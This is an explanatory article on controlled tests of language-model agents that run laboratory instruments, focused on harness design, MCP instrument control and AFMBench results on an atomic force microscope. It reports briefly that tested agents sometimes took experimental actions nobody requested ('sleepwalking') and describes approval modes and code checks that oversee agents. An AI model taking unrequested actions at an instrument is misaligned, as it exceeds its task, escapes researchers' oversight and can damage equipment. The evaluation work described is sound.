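# Laboratory-style controlled tests of language models as research assistants

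## What a controlled laboratory test of a model is

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. If other software passes its commands to a machine, the model can start a microscope scan, read the resulting file and choose the next scan. Since 2023, research groups and companies have tried models as research assistants in chemistry, biology and physics. A controlled laboratory test measures how well a model does such work. The testers give it a laboratory task under conditions they fix beforehand, and they judge the result by something other than the model's own account. People considering using a model in a laboratory will mostly want the test to show whether the model gets the work right every time (its reliability) and how much it can do without a person (its autonomy).

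### One request as an exam question and as a laboratory task

Take the request "measure the roughness of this surface". Roughness describes how far the heights on a surface stray from their average. An exam question supplies the heights. Suppose four points stand 0, 0, 0 and 4 nanometres high. Their mean is 1, so the points lie 1, 1, 1 and 3 nanometres away from it, and the average of those distances, the mean roughness, is 1.5 nanometres. Another common measure, the root-mean-square roughness, squares the distances before averaging them and takes the square root at the end. For a grid of heights *z* with *M* rows, *N* columns and mean height *z̄*, the formula is

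$$R_{rms}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(z_{ij}-\bar z)^2}$$

which gives about 1.73 nanometres for the four points. A grader needs to look at nothing but that number.

In the laboratory, the model has to obtain the heights itself. It might use an atomic force microscope, which moves a very fine tip across a sample and records the height line by line. The model has to choose the scan settings, lower the tip to the surface, run the scan and find the saved file. That file also contains friction images, so the model must select the height image before applying the formula. A wrong command while lowering the tip can damage the equipment. If the sample is slightly tilted, the measured heights include a slope, and the formula counts that slope as roughness unless someone subtracts it.

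So, unlike the exam question, the laboratory task needs a sample in place, a tip in a known position, a limit on time or attempts, and a result that somebody can check afterwards. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) class changing one microscope setting as a basic task, and capturing an image and analysing its roughness as an advanced one. They also found that models that did well on written materials-science questions did poorly at the microscope, which is the best reason to run a laboratory test.

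### What exactly the testers are testing

The testers examine an agent, which is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool (such as the command that starts a scan), sees the result and decides what to do next. Because a language model cannot lower a microscope tip by itself, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. In the roughness task, the harness determines whether the model can look things up in the microscope's manual, whether it sees error messages, and how often it may retry.

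In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point to programming agents whose results changed when designers gave the same model different commands and feedback. They conclude that a result belongs to the whole configured system, made up of the model, the harness, the environment it acts on and the person or institution that assigns the task. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic take the same view in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where they describe testing an agent as "evaluating the harness and the model working together". A statement that a certain model "can measure roughness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness the model ran in.

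### What makes the test controlled

In a controlled test, testers vary one thing and hold everything else fixed. The fixed conditions normally include the exact version of the model, the harness, the tools, the starting state and the budget of time, money or attempts. To compare models, testers change only the model. They can also repeat the test with one part removed, which is called an ablation, and use the change in score to measure how much that part mattered.

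Q-DevBench, the benchmark in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is an example of a controlled test, though its control is incomplete. It has 37 tasks from condensed-matter physics, each with a fixed starting state, a goal and a way to judge success. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Ten agent configurations tried every task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs. The agents could not open the underlying data files or the grading criteria, so they had to get their data by measuring. In an ablation, the team gave the agents clean data instead of instruments to separate measurement problems from analysis problems. But the ten configurations came from three commercial platforms, each with its own harness. Comparisons across platforms therefore involved different harnesses as well as different models, and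 the team says it cannot rank the underlying models from the scores.

The starting state is the hardest thing to hold fixed in a real laboratory. A tester can restore a computer from a saved copy before each run, but an instrument keeps its settings from the previous run, its readings drift, and a microscope tip wears down with use. The tenth agent to try the roughness task may work with a blunter tip than the first, and score lower for reasons unrelated to the model.

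Control also requires a comparison. A reading of 1.73 nanometres, for example, is hard to judge without a reference value, an expert's measurement of the same sample or another agent's result. A short program can check a numerical answer. For a plot with an interpretation, testers usually write a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. They often have a model judge, a second language model, read the record of the run and apply the rubric. Cai and colleagues removed everything that identified the agent before their judge saw the work.

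What the grader checks matters as much as who grades. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. The laboratory equivalent is an agent that reports a roughness value when there is no scan on the disk.

### Five kinds of test

The tests of 2025 and 2026 come in five kinds, which differ mainly in how much of a real laboratory they contain.

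In a **real-instrument** test, the agent operates actual hardware, as in AFMBench, the microscope benchmark by Mandal and colleagues. Noise, delays and wear occur without the test's designers having to anticipate them. These tests are slow because one microscope can serve only one agent at a time, and other groups cannot repeat them without similar equipment.

In a **simulated instrument** test, the agent sends commands to software that accepts a real instrument's commands and returns recorded or computed readings. Q-DevBench does this with readings from real experiments. *LabOSBench* (2026) instead has agents click through web copies of instrument control screens. To take an electron microscope image, for example, an agent must handle the chamber, vacuum and high voltage as well as the picture. Testers can reset simulated instruments at will and run many copies side by side, but the simulations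 omit some features of real instruments. Q-DevBench, for example, leaves out drift and hysteresis (a response that depends on what the instrument did before), which help make real measurements hard.

**Archived laboratory records.** In these tests, the agent operates no instrument. It receives files from past experiments and has to interpret them or choose the next step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decision points from real drug-discovery and genomics work, withheld what the laboratory had concluded and decided, and graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, has 100 tasks on the more routine work of reading raw data. (A wet lab is a laboratory where people or robots handle liquids, chemicals or biological samples.) Records are cheap to reuse, and an agent can't damage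 them. The weakness of a test like LabBench is that its answer key relies on the laboratory's own decision, which was reasonable but perhaps not the only reasonable choice, so an agent with a different good idea may lose marks.

**Proposals carried out in a real laboratory.** The model proposes an experiment, people or robots perform it, and the results go back to the model for the next proposal. When each round of results decides the next experiment, the arrangement is called a closed loop. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), human scientists did the bench work when OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio tested GPT-5 on a method for copying DNA. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory ran the experiments. Success in these tests is a measured result, such as a higher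 yield, so no grading rubric is needed, but it is harder to tell how much credit the model deserves. Unless a human team or a standard optimization program works on the same problem with the same budget, an improvement may show only that the method was easy to improve.

One kind of controlled test measures how people perform when they work with a model. Testers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, then compare how well the two groups do laboratory work. The difference is called the uplift. A benchmark score can't replace this comparison, because even if a model can describe the right procedure, a beginner may not know what to ask or may have unsteady hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind with novices. Earlier hands-on studies in the field were few, and most were either short or had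 ten or fewer participants.

### Demonstrations and measurements

Coscientist and ChemCrow, the systems that drew attention to the idea, both date from 2023, and their laboratory results were demonstrations. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, built Coscientist by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 four commands, to search the web, run Python code, consult documentation and run an experiment. They demonstrated it on six tasks, one of which was to carry out two well-known palladium-catalysed reactions with a pipetting robot. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program used the wrong name for a heating module command, so Coscientist consulted the documentation, corrected the name and ran the program. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

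*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a system that gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools and a synthesis robot at IBM. ChemCrow planned and ran the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and all four syntheses produced the intended compound.

Four successes in four syntheses are compatible with a success rate far below 100 percent, since a system that fails half the time will still succeed four times in a row in one case out of sixteen. Being 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent would require about 300 runs without a failure. Even this arithmetic is optimistic, because it assumes that the four syntheses were a random draw from everything a chemist might request, and Zhu and Cai describe them as selected. Their rule is that demonstrating a capability does not establish how often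 it succeeds. Coscientist and ChemCrow are still valid demonstrations, and Coscientist succeeded as the "proof of concept" that Boiko and colleagues called it.

Both papers included some measurements, but only of written answers and recorded data. Boiko and colleagues graded synthesis plans for seven compounds and had the model search for good reaction conditions in datasets where every yield was already known. Bran and colleagues had four chemists compare ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks, and had a model judge grade the same answers. The chemists preferred ChemCrow, mostly because its chemistry was right. The model judge rated plain GPT-4 higher, although its answers were often wrong, because they were fluent and looked complete. The judge's instructions covered only whether an answer addressed the task and whether its reasoning was sound. A judge is less likely to make that mistake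 when its rubric contains the correct values.

### Reliability and autonomy

Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when testers repeat the same task or reword it slightly. An average score does not reveal it. Suppose two agents each score 75 percent on 20 tasks. The first always completes the same 15 tasks and always fails the other five, so a laboratory can give it those 15 and keep the rest. The second has a 75 percent chance of completing each task, so the laboratory can't rely on it for any of them; its chance of completing a given task three times in a row is about 42 percent. Besides consistency, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, consider whether performance holds up when conditions change a little, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and how much harm its failures do. Harm is especially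 important in a laboratory, where one failed run may produce a wrong number and another may break an instrument.

Autonomy is how much of the work an agent does without human decisions, corrections or physical help. An agent can need one of these without the others. In Coscientist's palladium reactions, people moved the plates between machines by hand but made none of the decisions. In another task, Coscientist had to identify which wells of a plate held which colour, and it succeeded only after a prompt told it to think about how colours absorb light. A laboratory could replace the manual help by buying robotics, but the prompt supplied part of the thinking. Zhu and Cai therefore reject any single scale of autonomy, and want reports to state separately who chose the goal, who turned it into actions and what the machinery could do.

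### A working instrument and a valid finding

Zhu and Cai write that "instrument success and scientific validity require different evaluators," a distinction that applies to all of these tests. An agent may follow a protocol exactly, obtain a sound measurement and draw a consistent conclusion, yet still have overlooked another explanation or asked the wrong question. In a simple version of this problem, Coscientist's code for analysing a caffeine sample ran successfully at a remote laboratory, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample.

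A more expensive case is the A-Lab in Berkeley, an automated materials laboratory that combines robots with machine learning. As Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, a 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers then disputed the results of the robots' experiments, questioning whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the paper's claims. Its authors later issued a correction.

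The roughness task has the same two layers. A log file can show that the scan ran with the right settings, and a program can confirm that the agent applied the formula correctly. Noticing that most of the 1.73 nanometres is tilt takes a further check, either by someone who knows the sample or against a rubric that such a person wrote.

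## How a model is connected to laboratory instruments

Before a microscope can run a roughness scan, software or a person has to turn the model's text into input the microscope responds to. The model can write a program for the instrument, call a ready-made function, send a plan to software that schedules several machines, click through the instrument's control screen, or write instructions for a person to follow. These methods fail in different ways, and a test's result depends partly on which one the testers chose.

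### Writing code for the instrument

Many instruments have an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that a program can use to control them. The model receives a request, often with the instrument's manual, and writes a script. Running the script returns a reading, a data file or an error message.

In the earlier work, a person passed text between the model and the instrument. In *Synergizing Human Expertise and AI Efficiency with Language Model for Microscopy Operation*, Liu, Checa and Vasudevan (2024) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave GPT-4 the guide to their own Python software for scanning probe microscopes, such as the atomic force microscope. For a scan along a line, GPT-4 chose the right two functions and put them in the right order. For a spiral scan with 5 volts on the tip, it added the voltage to the spiral function, which is not how that software applies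 it. The researchers blame this error on the guide's lack of detail about the hardware. GPT-4 also treated "apply a pulse at this spot" as a single command. Some microscopes work that way, but this one needs one command to move the tip and another to apply the pulse. GPT-4 wrote the correct script once the researchers told it which functions to use. Its interpretations of the data were mostly textbook definitions, and some were wrong. The study presents worked examples, so it gives no success rate.

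Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025), in *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, also started by asking ChatGPT for control code in small pieces and trying each piece on the hardware before requesting the next. The finished code ran a motorised stage and a source meter (an instrument that applies a voltage and measures the current) as a camera that records one pixel at a time. They then automated the exchange with a program that ran GPT-4.1's code on the source meter and sent the output or error message back to the model. The model revised the code until it measured how the current through a light-sensitive resistor changes with voltage.

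That was one successful measurement on a simple component. Error messages helped by showing the model when its code had crashed, but a script that runs and measures the wrong thing produces none. Xie and colleagues recommend testing generated code in an isolated environment under human supervision, and they consider current models unsuited to experiments that need decisions in less than a second.

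Giving the model a few tested functions leaves less room for error. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) describes agents that run an X-ray microscope, which nobody may approach while the beam is on. The agents used the same predefined Python functions that the human operators already used to move and scan the sample. Results on the hardest task still ranged from 0 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 25 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100 percent with OpenAI's o3, according to *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026).

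Adamidis and colleagues also measured how much freshly written code varies between identical requests. They gave three commercial assistants the same data on the light emitted by a semiconductor film, and asked each four times for the exponent relating the light's intensity to the excitation power. GPT-5.5's answers ranged from 0.899 to 1.000, and it changed how it subtracted the background between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers ranged from 1.001 to 1.025, but it usually fitted the wrong feature of the spectrum. Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced a valid fit. When a model instead called a fixed program that followed one researcher's procedure, the answer was 1.025 all four times.

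The comparison is biased towards the fixed program, because the team had built it from a thirty-question interview with that researcher, while the commercial assistants received only a plain-language request. A mistake in the program would also recur in every run, so repeated answers are not necessarily correct. In practice, the advantage of a fixed program is that a scientist can check it once, whereas new code needs checking every time.

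### Calling ready-made tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in 2024, is an open standard for offering such programs to a model. An MCP server can provide tools that perform actions, read-only resources such as files and status feeds, and reusable prompt templates (*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing*, 2025). For the roughness task, a server might offer a scanning tool with a short description and a list of arguments, such as scan width and speed. The model supplies the tool's name and argument values, and the server runs the tool's code and returns a result.

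*NIMO Controller* (2026) gives two reasons for using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect robots, planning software and data sources. Many agent programs already support it, and it works on a wide range of operating systems, which matters because automated laboratories often depend on old computers.

A typical failure with this kind of connection is a well-formed request for something physically impossible. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) give the examples of a microscope stage tilted by 95 degrees and a negative exposure time. Their server compares each value with an allowed range, such as −80 to +80 degrees for the tilt, before sending anything to the instrument. If a value is out of range, the model gets an error naming the faulty argument and can try again. They tested this only on a simulator,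 and they decline to call it safety because an exposure within the range can still damage a delicate sample. Two other obstacles are unrelated to the model's abilities. Manufacturers' control software often loads only inside their own programs, and many facilities forbid instrument computers to connect to outside networks, which rules out models that run in the cloud.

Instruments also keep their settings between calls and take time to act, unlike most software tools. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a protocol between agents and instruments, argues that MCP does not cover these differences. Older laboratory standards don't solve the problem either, because they assume a program that knows in advance exactly which command to send.

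*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers practical remedies from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It suggests giving the agent one tool for acquiring an image instead of separate tools for the motors, shutter and detector. If a scan takes an hour, the harness can return a job number at once and deliver the result later, so the agent can do other work in the meantime. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the harness should check whether the scan started before requesting another.

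One of the facility's MCP servers, BAIT MCP, lets an agent read a motor's position during a scan but not move the motor. The control system enforces this by running only one operation at a time, so the limit holds even if the agent tries to move the motor. However, the control system cannot detect a person or another program moving the motor by a different path. BAIT MCP has no approval step of its own, so movements go unreviewed unless the harness asks a person to confirm them. Two agents using the same server and model can therefore differ greatly in how much a person supervises them.

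### InstrMCP step by step

InstrMCP is the software that Cai and colleagues built to connect programming agents to physics instruments, and Q-DevBench runs on it. The agent and the scientist share a Jupyter notebook, a document made of cells that hold code, results and notes. In a typical measurement, a magnet applies a changing field to a sample while a lock-in amplifier, an instrument that picks out weak signals, records the response:

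1. The agent asks which instruments are connected. The reply lists the magnet, with a range of −9 to 9 tesla, and the amplifier's channels.
2. It writes code in a new notebook cell for a sweep, meaning a series of readings taken while one setting changes. This one covers the magnet's full range in 200 points and records two channels.
3. It runs the cell, and the sweep begins.
4. It calls a tool that waits for the sweep to finish, for at most 600 seconds.
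5. It asks the database about the new dataset, then loads and analyses the data in the notebook.

With InstrMCP, the agent communicates through MCP tools but writes the measurement code itself, and a sweep over the wrong range would run without raising an error.

Most of the query tools can give a short or a detailed reply. When asked about an instrument, InstrMCP by default returns the instrument's name and a list of its parameters; the detailed reply adds the full structure and the limits on each setting. Short replies reduce the text the model has to process at every step. However, a short reply to a request for a reading gives only the value, while the detailed reply adds when the reading was taken and whether it came from stored memory. An agent that never asks for details could mistake an old reading for a new one.

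InstrMCP also adds hints to its replies. When the agent runs code that starts a sweep, the reply includes a suggestion to call the waiting tool. When the agent lists past experiments, the reply includes a pointer to the tool for loading the data, which can supply suitable code. These hints prevent simple errors, such as analysing a sweep that is still running, but they also supply steps that the agent is being tested on. If an agent waits correctly after such a hint, we can't tell from the run whether it would have waited without one.

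No fixed set of tools can cover every experiment, so the agent can define new ones during a session. It supplies a Python function, a specification of the arguments and a description. The new tool is available immediately and has direct access to the instruments. In a real laboratory, these tools stay on disk for later sessions. In the benchmark, Cai and colleagues delete them before each task so that tools made for one task can't help with another. The scores therefore don't measure whether an agent improves as it accumulates tools.

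InstrMCP has three permission levels. In safe mode, the agent can only read instrument settings, the database and the notebook. Unsafe mode also lets it edit and run notebook cells, but the scientist must first approve each action in a consent dialog. Dangerous mode approves everything automatically, and Cai and colleagues intend it for simulations and for well-understood experiments that run unattended. At every level, a separate check scans submitted code for risky patterns, such as attempts to start other programs. The team treats this check only as an additional safeguard and has not tested whether someone could deliberately get around it.

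All the Q-DevBench runs used dangerous mode, which skips the approval dialog, because nobody could sit and approve every step. The runs therefore don't show whether a scientist would notice a bad command in the dialog, or what an agent does after a scientist refuses one. A scientist who has already approved many harmless cells may read later ones less closely.

### Planning for several machines

Many experiments need several machines in sequence, for example a robot arm to fetch a beaker, a dispenser to fill it and a sensor to measure the result. An orchestration system assigns tasks to the machines and schedules them. The agent sends this system a protocol, which is a structured plan of tasks and settings. The system returns validation errors or, once the plan has run, the run's status and data.

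Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, built an agent into one such system, the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS). A scientist types a request, and the agent looks up the available machines through more than 40 MCP tools and writes a protocol, which also appears as an editable diagram. EOS then checks that each machine exists, that no two tasks are waiting for each other, and that the settings are within their limits. It returns all the errors together so the agent can correct them in one pass. The agent can read data freely, but a person must approve any action that changes something.

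In a simulated colour-mixing laboratory, the agent wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97 percent). Thirty-five of the trials repeated a single request, and 33 of those succeeded. Validation can explain only a few of the successes, because the agent needed an average of 0.1 corrections per run. Validation also missed the errors in both failed trials. One protocol lacked a line in a part of the code that EOS does not check, and the other mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker.

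A harder example, a 15-task plan for purifying a drug compound by crystallisation, shows a clearer limit of the validation. The agent's first version aimed only for a high yield, while the original laboratory's plan also aimed for purity and the removal of impurities. Validation can miss a wrong goal because every setting in the plan may still be within its limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues name unstated assumptions, such as which goals matter, as the main source of errors. When they gave the agent a tool for asking questions, it asked which goals to pursue before writing the plan, which made it less autonomous but more likely to produce a useful result. The 97 percent figure measures how often the agent wrote a correct plan, not how often real machines could carry one out.

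### Using the screen, or a person

When an instrument has no API that an agent can reach, the agent uses the instrument's on-screen controls, as a human operator would. It receives a screenshot, replies with one mouse or keyboard action, and receives a new screenshot. In *LabOSBench*, which tests this approach, agents click in the wrong place, move a slider too far, or respond to a mistake in ways that make it worse. Focusing an image is especially hard because the agent has to judge sharpness from a screenshot after every adjustment, whereas a tool call could return sharpness as a number.

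The remaining route needs no electronic connection. The model writes instructions, and a person carries them out and reports back with a description or a measurement. Instructions often fail because they leave something out. Liu and colleagues note that experienced microscope operators tend to keep their procedures in their heads. When Adamidis and colleagues interviewed their researcher, seven of the thirty answers contradicted the program they had already written. A model that writes instructions without such an interview is likely to make similar mistakes.

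A skilled scientist carrying out the model's instructions may quietly correct a bad step, and the model then gets credit for the correction. Testers who want to judge the model alone have to record every departure from those instructions.

### The same model in a different harness

In *LabOSBench*, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 73 percent of the subtasks on its own and 81 percent inside an agent framework called GTA1. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 62 percent on its own, 66 percent in one framework and only 46 percent in another. Each subtask had just two runs, so the gap between 62 and 66 percent may be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the 16-point drop in the second framework.

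Programming tests show similar gaps. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Differences like these need to be compared with chance variation, because an agent's score varies even between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three programming harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model, but some pairings of model and harness showed large effects. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, in part because it did not continue replies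 that had hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of them.

How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models under different harnesses and found agreement ranging from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower value is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

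Liu and Han's result is good evidence against crediting every gain to a harness, but it may not apply to laboratories. Their three harnesses all let a model run commands and edit files on a computer. Laboratory harnesses differ in what they let the model do. One may offer a single tool that takes a complete image, and another may offer only a screenshot and a mouse. Some also contain advice. Cai and colleagues used feedback from agents to improve InstrMCP's tool descriptions and error messages before the Q-DevBench runs, so the scores come from an interface already adjusted for agents.

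Such effects are hard to detect in small tests. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time, and Q-DevBench has fewer than 45 tasks. Repeating each task, as Q-DevBench does, helps, but separating the effect of the model from that of the interface would take another experiment, such as running the same agent repeatedly both with and without InstrMCP's hints.

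## Testing models on a real atomic force microscope

The main benchmark on real hardware is AFMBench. Mandal and colleagues published its tasks and logs, so readers can check what the scores measure.

### How the microscope works

The atomic force microscope is now forty years old, as Alsteens, Meyer and colleagues recount in *Atomic force microscopy from nanoscale imaging to holistic exploration*. It moves a fine tip across a sample. The tip sits at the end of a cantilever, a tiny springboard that bends when the surface pushes or pulls on the tip. A light detector measures the bending, and a feedback controller raises or lowers the tip to return the bending to a chosen value, the setpoint. The height image is a record of these movements. Three settings, called the P, I and D gains, determine how strongly the controller reacts to the current error (the difference between the bending and the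 setpoint), the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. If the gains are too low, the tip fails to follow the surface, and if they are too high, electrical noise gets into the image. The tip crosses each line twice, forward and back, so an operator can judge the gains by how well the two passes match.

An atomic force microscope is a demanding test because a single request can involve choosing a cantilever, setting the gains, lowering the tip, scanning and analysing the image, in that order. The operator also has to infer the state of the tip from the images, since no readout shows it.

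### AILA

The harness, AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant), comes from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and partners in Denmark and Germany. Its planner reads the user's request and passes it to one of two agents.

The instrument agent has two tools. One searches a collection of short, working code fragments that the team took from the microscope's documentation, leaving out the riskiest operations. The other runs a Python script on the microscope and returns either a success message or the error. The agent is instructed to adapt the fragments and not to write new code. When a script fails, the agent can correct it and try again, up to 20 times.

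The data agent works mostly with saved files. Its image analyser calculates friction and roughness with built-in formulas, and for other questions it can run Python code that the model writes. Its image optimiser tunes the gains.

If an agent's reply contains NEED HELP, the software passes the task and its history to the other agent. A reply containing FINAL ANSWER ends the run.

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) note in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, the preprint of the journal article, that AILA could neither move the sample stage nor align the laser. A person has to prepare the microscope before the system can carry out complete experiments "with all the necessary work steps autonomously", as team member Lothar Wondraczek describes its abilities in Körner's *The autonomous microscope*, an announcement from the University of Jena.

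### The 100 tasks

AFMBench has 100 tasks. The team classes 56 as basic and 44 as advanced. Sixty-nine tasks need several tools, and 17 need both agents. Each model tried every task three times.

Those labels make the benchmark sound harder than it is. Setting the image width to 200 nanometres counts as a task for several tools, because the agent looks up a code fragment with one tool and runs it with another. Although the team describes AFMBench as requiring physical execution, the instrument agent takes part in only 66 tasks. Most of the others start from a saved image. In one, for example, the agent has to count the grid squares in the image.

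Fifty tasks need only what the team calls documentation, which in practice means finding the right command and running it. Fourteen need only analysis, ten need only calculation, and most of the rest combine two or more of these.

One of the actual tasks, similar to the roughness request in the first section, is to take an image 100 nanometres square and report its average roughness. In a successful run, the planner chooses the instrument agent, which retrieves the code fragment for setting the image size, enters 100 nanometres and runs it. The agent then retrieves the fragment that starts a scan. This fragment already includes a loop that checks every three seconds whether the scan has finished, so the model does not have to add one. The microscope saves the file, and the instrument agent replies with NEED HELP. The data agent then runs the image analyser with the roughness option on and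 returns the result as the FINAL ANSWER.

AILA's tools therefore handle much of what made the laboratory version of this request harder than the exam question. The analyser selects the height image from the file and applies the formula, without correcting for tilt. The task mainly tests whether the model can find the right fragments, edit them correctly and hand the work over at the right moment.

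The researchers graded the runs by hand. They looked in the microscope's software to see whether a setting had changed or a scan had run, read the log, and checked roughness and friction values with a separate program. A correct run earned one point and a partly correct run half a point. A run with experimental steps that nobody had requested earned nothing.

### Results for four models from 2024

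All four models are 2024 versions, so their scores are out of date. The types of error they made still show which parts of the work caused trouble.

| Model | Average score | Error rate | Main type of error (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 29% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 51.6% | Wrong agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | 60.6% | Faulty code (32%) |
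| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% | 66.6% | Faulty code (32%), then wrong agent (27.3%) |

Each model's two percentages add up to less than 100, presumably because partly correct runs earned half a point and did not count as errors.

GPT-4o scored 88.3 percent on documentation tasks, 56.7 percent on calculation and 33.3 percent on analysis. It did worse on tasks that combined two of these, scoring 36.7 percent on documentation plus calculation and 23.3 percent on documentation plus analysis. If the two parts succeeded or failed independently, its expected scores would be about 50 and 29 percent. The shortfall could mean that handing work from one agent to the other causes extra failures, but there are so few combined tasks that it could also be chance. GPT-3.5 scored 63.7 percent on documentation and 3.3 percent on calculation, or one correct run in thirty. Neither GPT-3.5 nor Llama 3.3 completed any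 of the combined tasks.

The harness is a likely explanation for the low analysis scores. The team used the models as text-only systems, so none of them saw an image. To count the squares in a grid, the agent had to write a program that found them in a table of heights.

Code that agents write during a task is also a weak point in newer work. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) tested agents on X-ray microscopes made by their employer, Zeiss. When their agent examined a plastic part from start to finish, its least reliable step was finding defects in the reconstructed image, for which it wrote its own Python. It was more reliable at moving the stage and calculating distances, because fixed tools did the arithmetic.

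In one logged error, a user asked for a P gain of 100, and the script stopped because it referred to the microscope's application without having defined it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common mistake was sending a task to the wrong agent. When a user asked it to open a saved image and count the squares, the planner sent the request to the instrument agent, which searched the microscope code for a way to open the file, even though, according to its description, the tool contains no code for displaying images. Claude's successful runs averaged zero calls to the data agent. All the models also sometimes took actions beyond the request, which the team calls "sleepwalking".

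### Changing the agents, the protocol and the wording

Mandal and colleagues made three further checks, all of them small.

To test the two-agent design, the team gave a single agent all the tools and ran ten of the tasks three times each. GPT-4o's score fell from 70 to 58 percent, and the other three models' scores hardly changed. The team concludes that several agents systematically outperform one, but ten tasks are too few to support that. Even if the 30 runs on each side were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

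Johnson and Abshire's larger comparison does not support the conclusion either. They ran one, two and three agents on 15 tests with five models, and found no consistent gain from adding agents. A single agent used up to 10,000 fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per test than a pair. Pairs more often exceeded the limits on time or number of calls, while single agents more often failed for reaching the result without the exact tool or sequence the test expected. Laboratories have no good reason to assume that more agents will help, although most of this testing ran on a simulator, and the number of agents may matter more in a harness like AILA, where several tools have similar names.

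In the second check, the team connected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the same tools through the Model Context Protocol, again on ten tasks. It scored 37 percent, against 43 percent in the original framework. The article presents this as confirmation that the weak performance is inherent to the model and not a result of the framework. But Mandal and colleagues state in the preprint that Claude received the same instructions and functions both times. The check therefore rules out a fault in the connection, but not the possibility that clearer tool descriptions or a different division of labour would have fixed Claude's main problem, which was choosing the wrong tool or agent.

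The third check was about the wording of requests. GPT-4o had to measure how friction on graphite changes as the tip presses harder, which means setting a series of setpoints, scanning at each one, calculating the average friction and plotting the results. The team tried five wordings:

| Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Detailed description with NEED HELP and FINAL ANSWER | Completed |
| The same task divided into numbered steps, with both phrases | Completed |
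| One short request | Wrong experiment |
| Detailed description without the two phrases | Partly completed, second agent not called |
| Detailed description with the two phrases in lower case | Partly completed, second agent not called |

The last row differs from the first only in its capital letters. A human assistant would ignore the difference, but AILA's software searches the model's replies for the capitalised phrases, and GPT-4o probably copied the user's spelling. This failure is due at least as much to the software as to the model, and a programmer could fix it in a few minutes.

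The short request is a less clear case. The team concludes that more detailed prompts consistently made the model more reliable, but the short request also asked for a different experiment. It specified setpoints from 0.2 to 1.2 volts in steps of 0.4, which do not land on 1.2, while the detailed request used steps of 0.2. The team also lists only one outcome for each wording, so nobody can tell how often the same wording would succeed if repeated. The check does show that a scientist who was unaware of the two phrases could have made a clear request and received only half an experiment.

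### Question-answering and laboratory skill

This work is best known for the claim that knowledge of a field does not translate into experimental ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on earlier question-answering benchmarks in materials science, but it scored almost 20 points below GPT-4o on AFMBench.

That is one reversal among four models. If Llama 3.3 came third and GPT-3.5 fourth on the written questions, as they did on AFMBench, the two rankings would differ only in the order of the top two models. Their rank correlation would be 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. With only four models, such a pattern could not show that written scores are useless for prediction.

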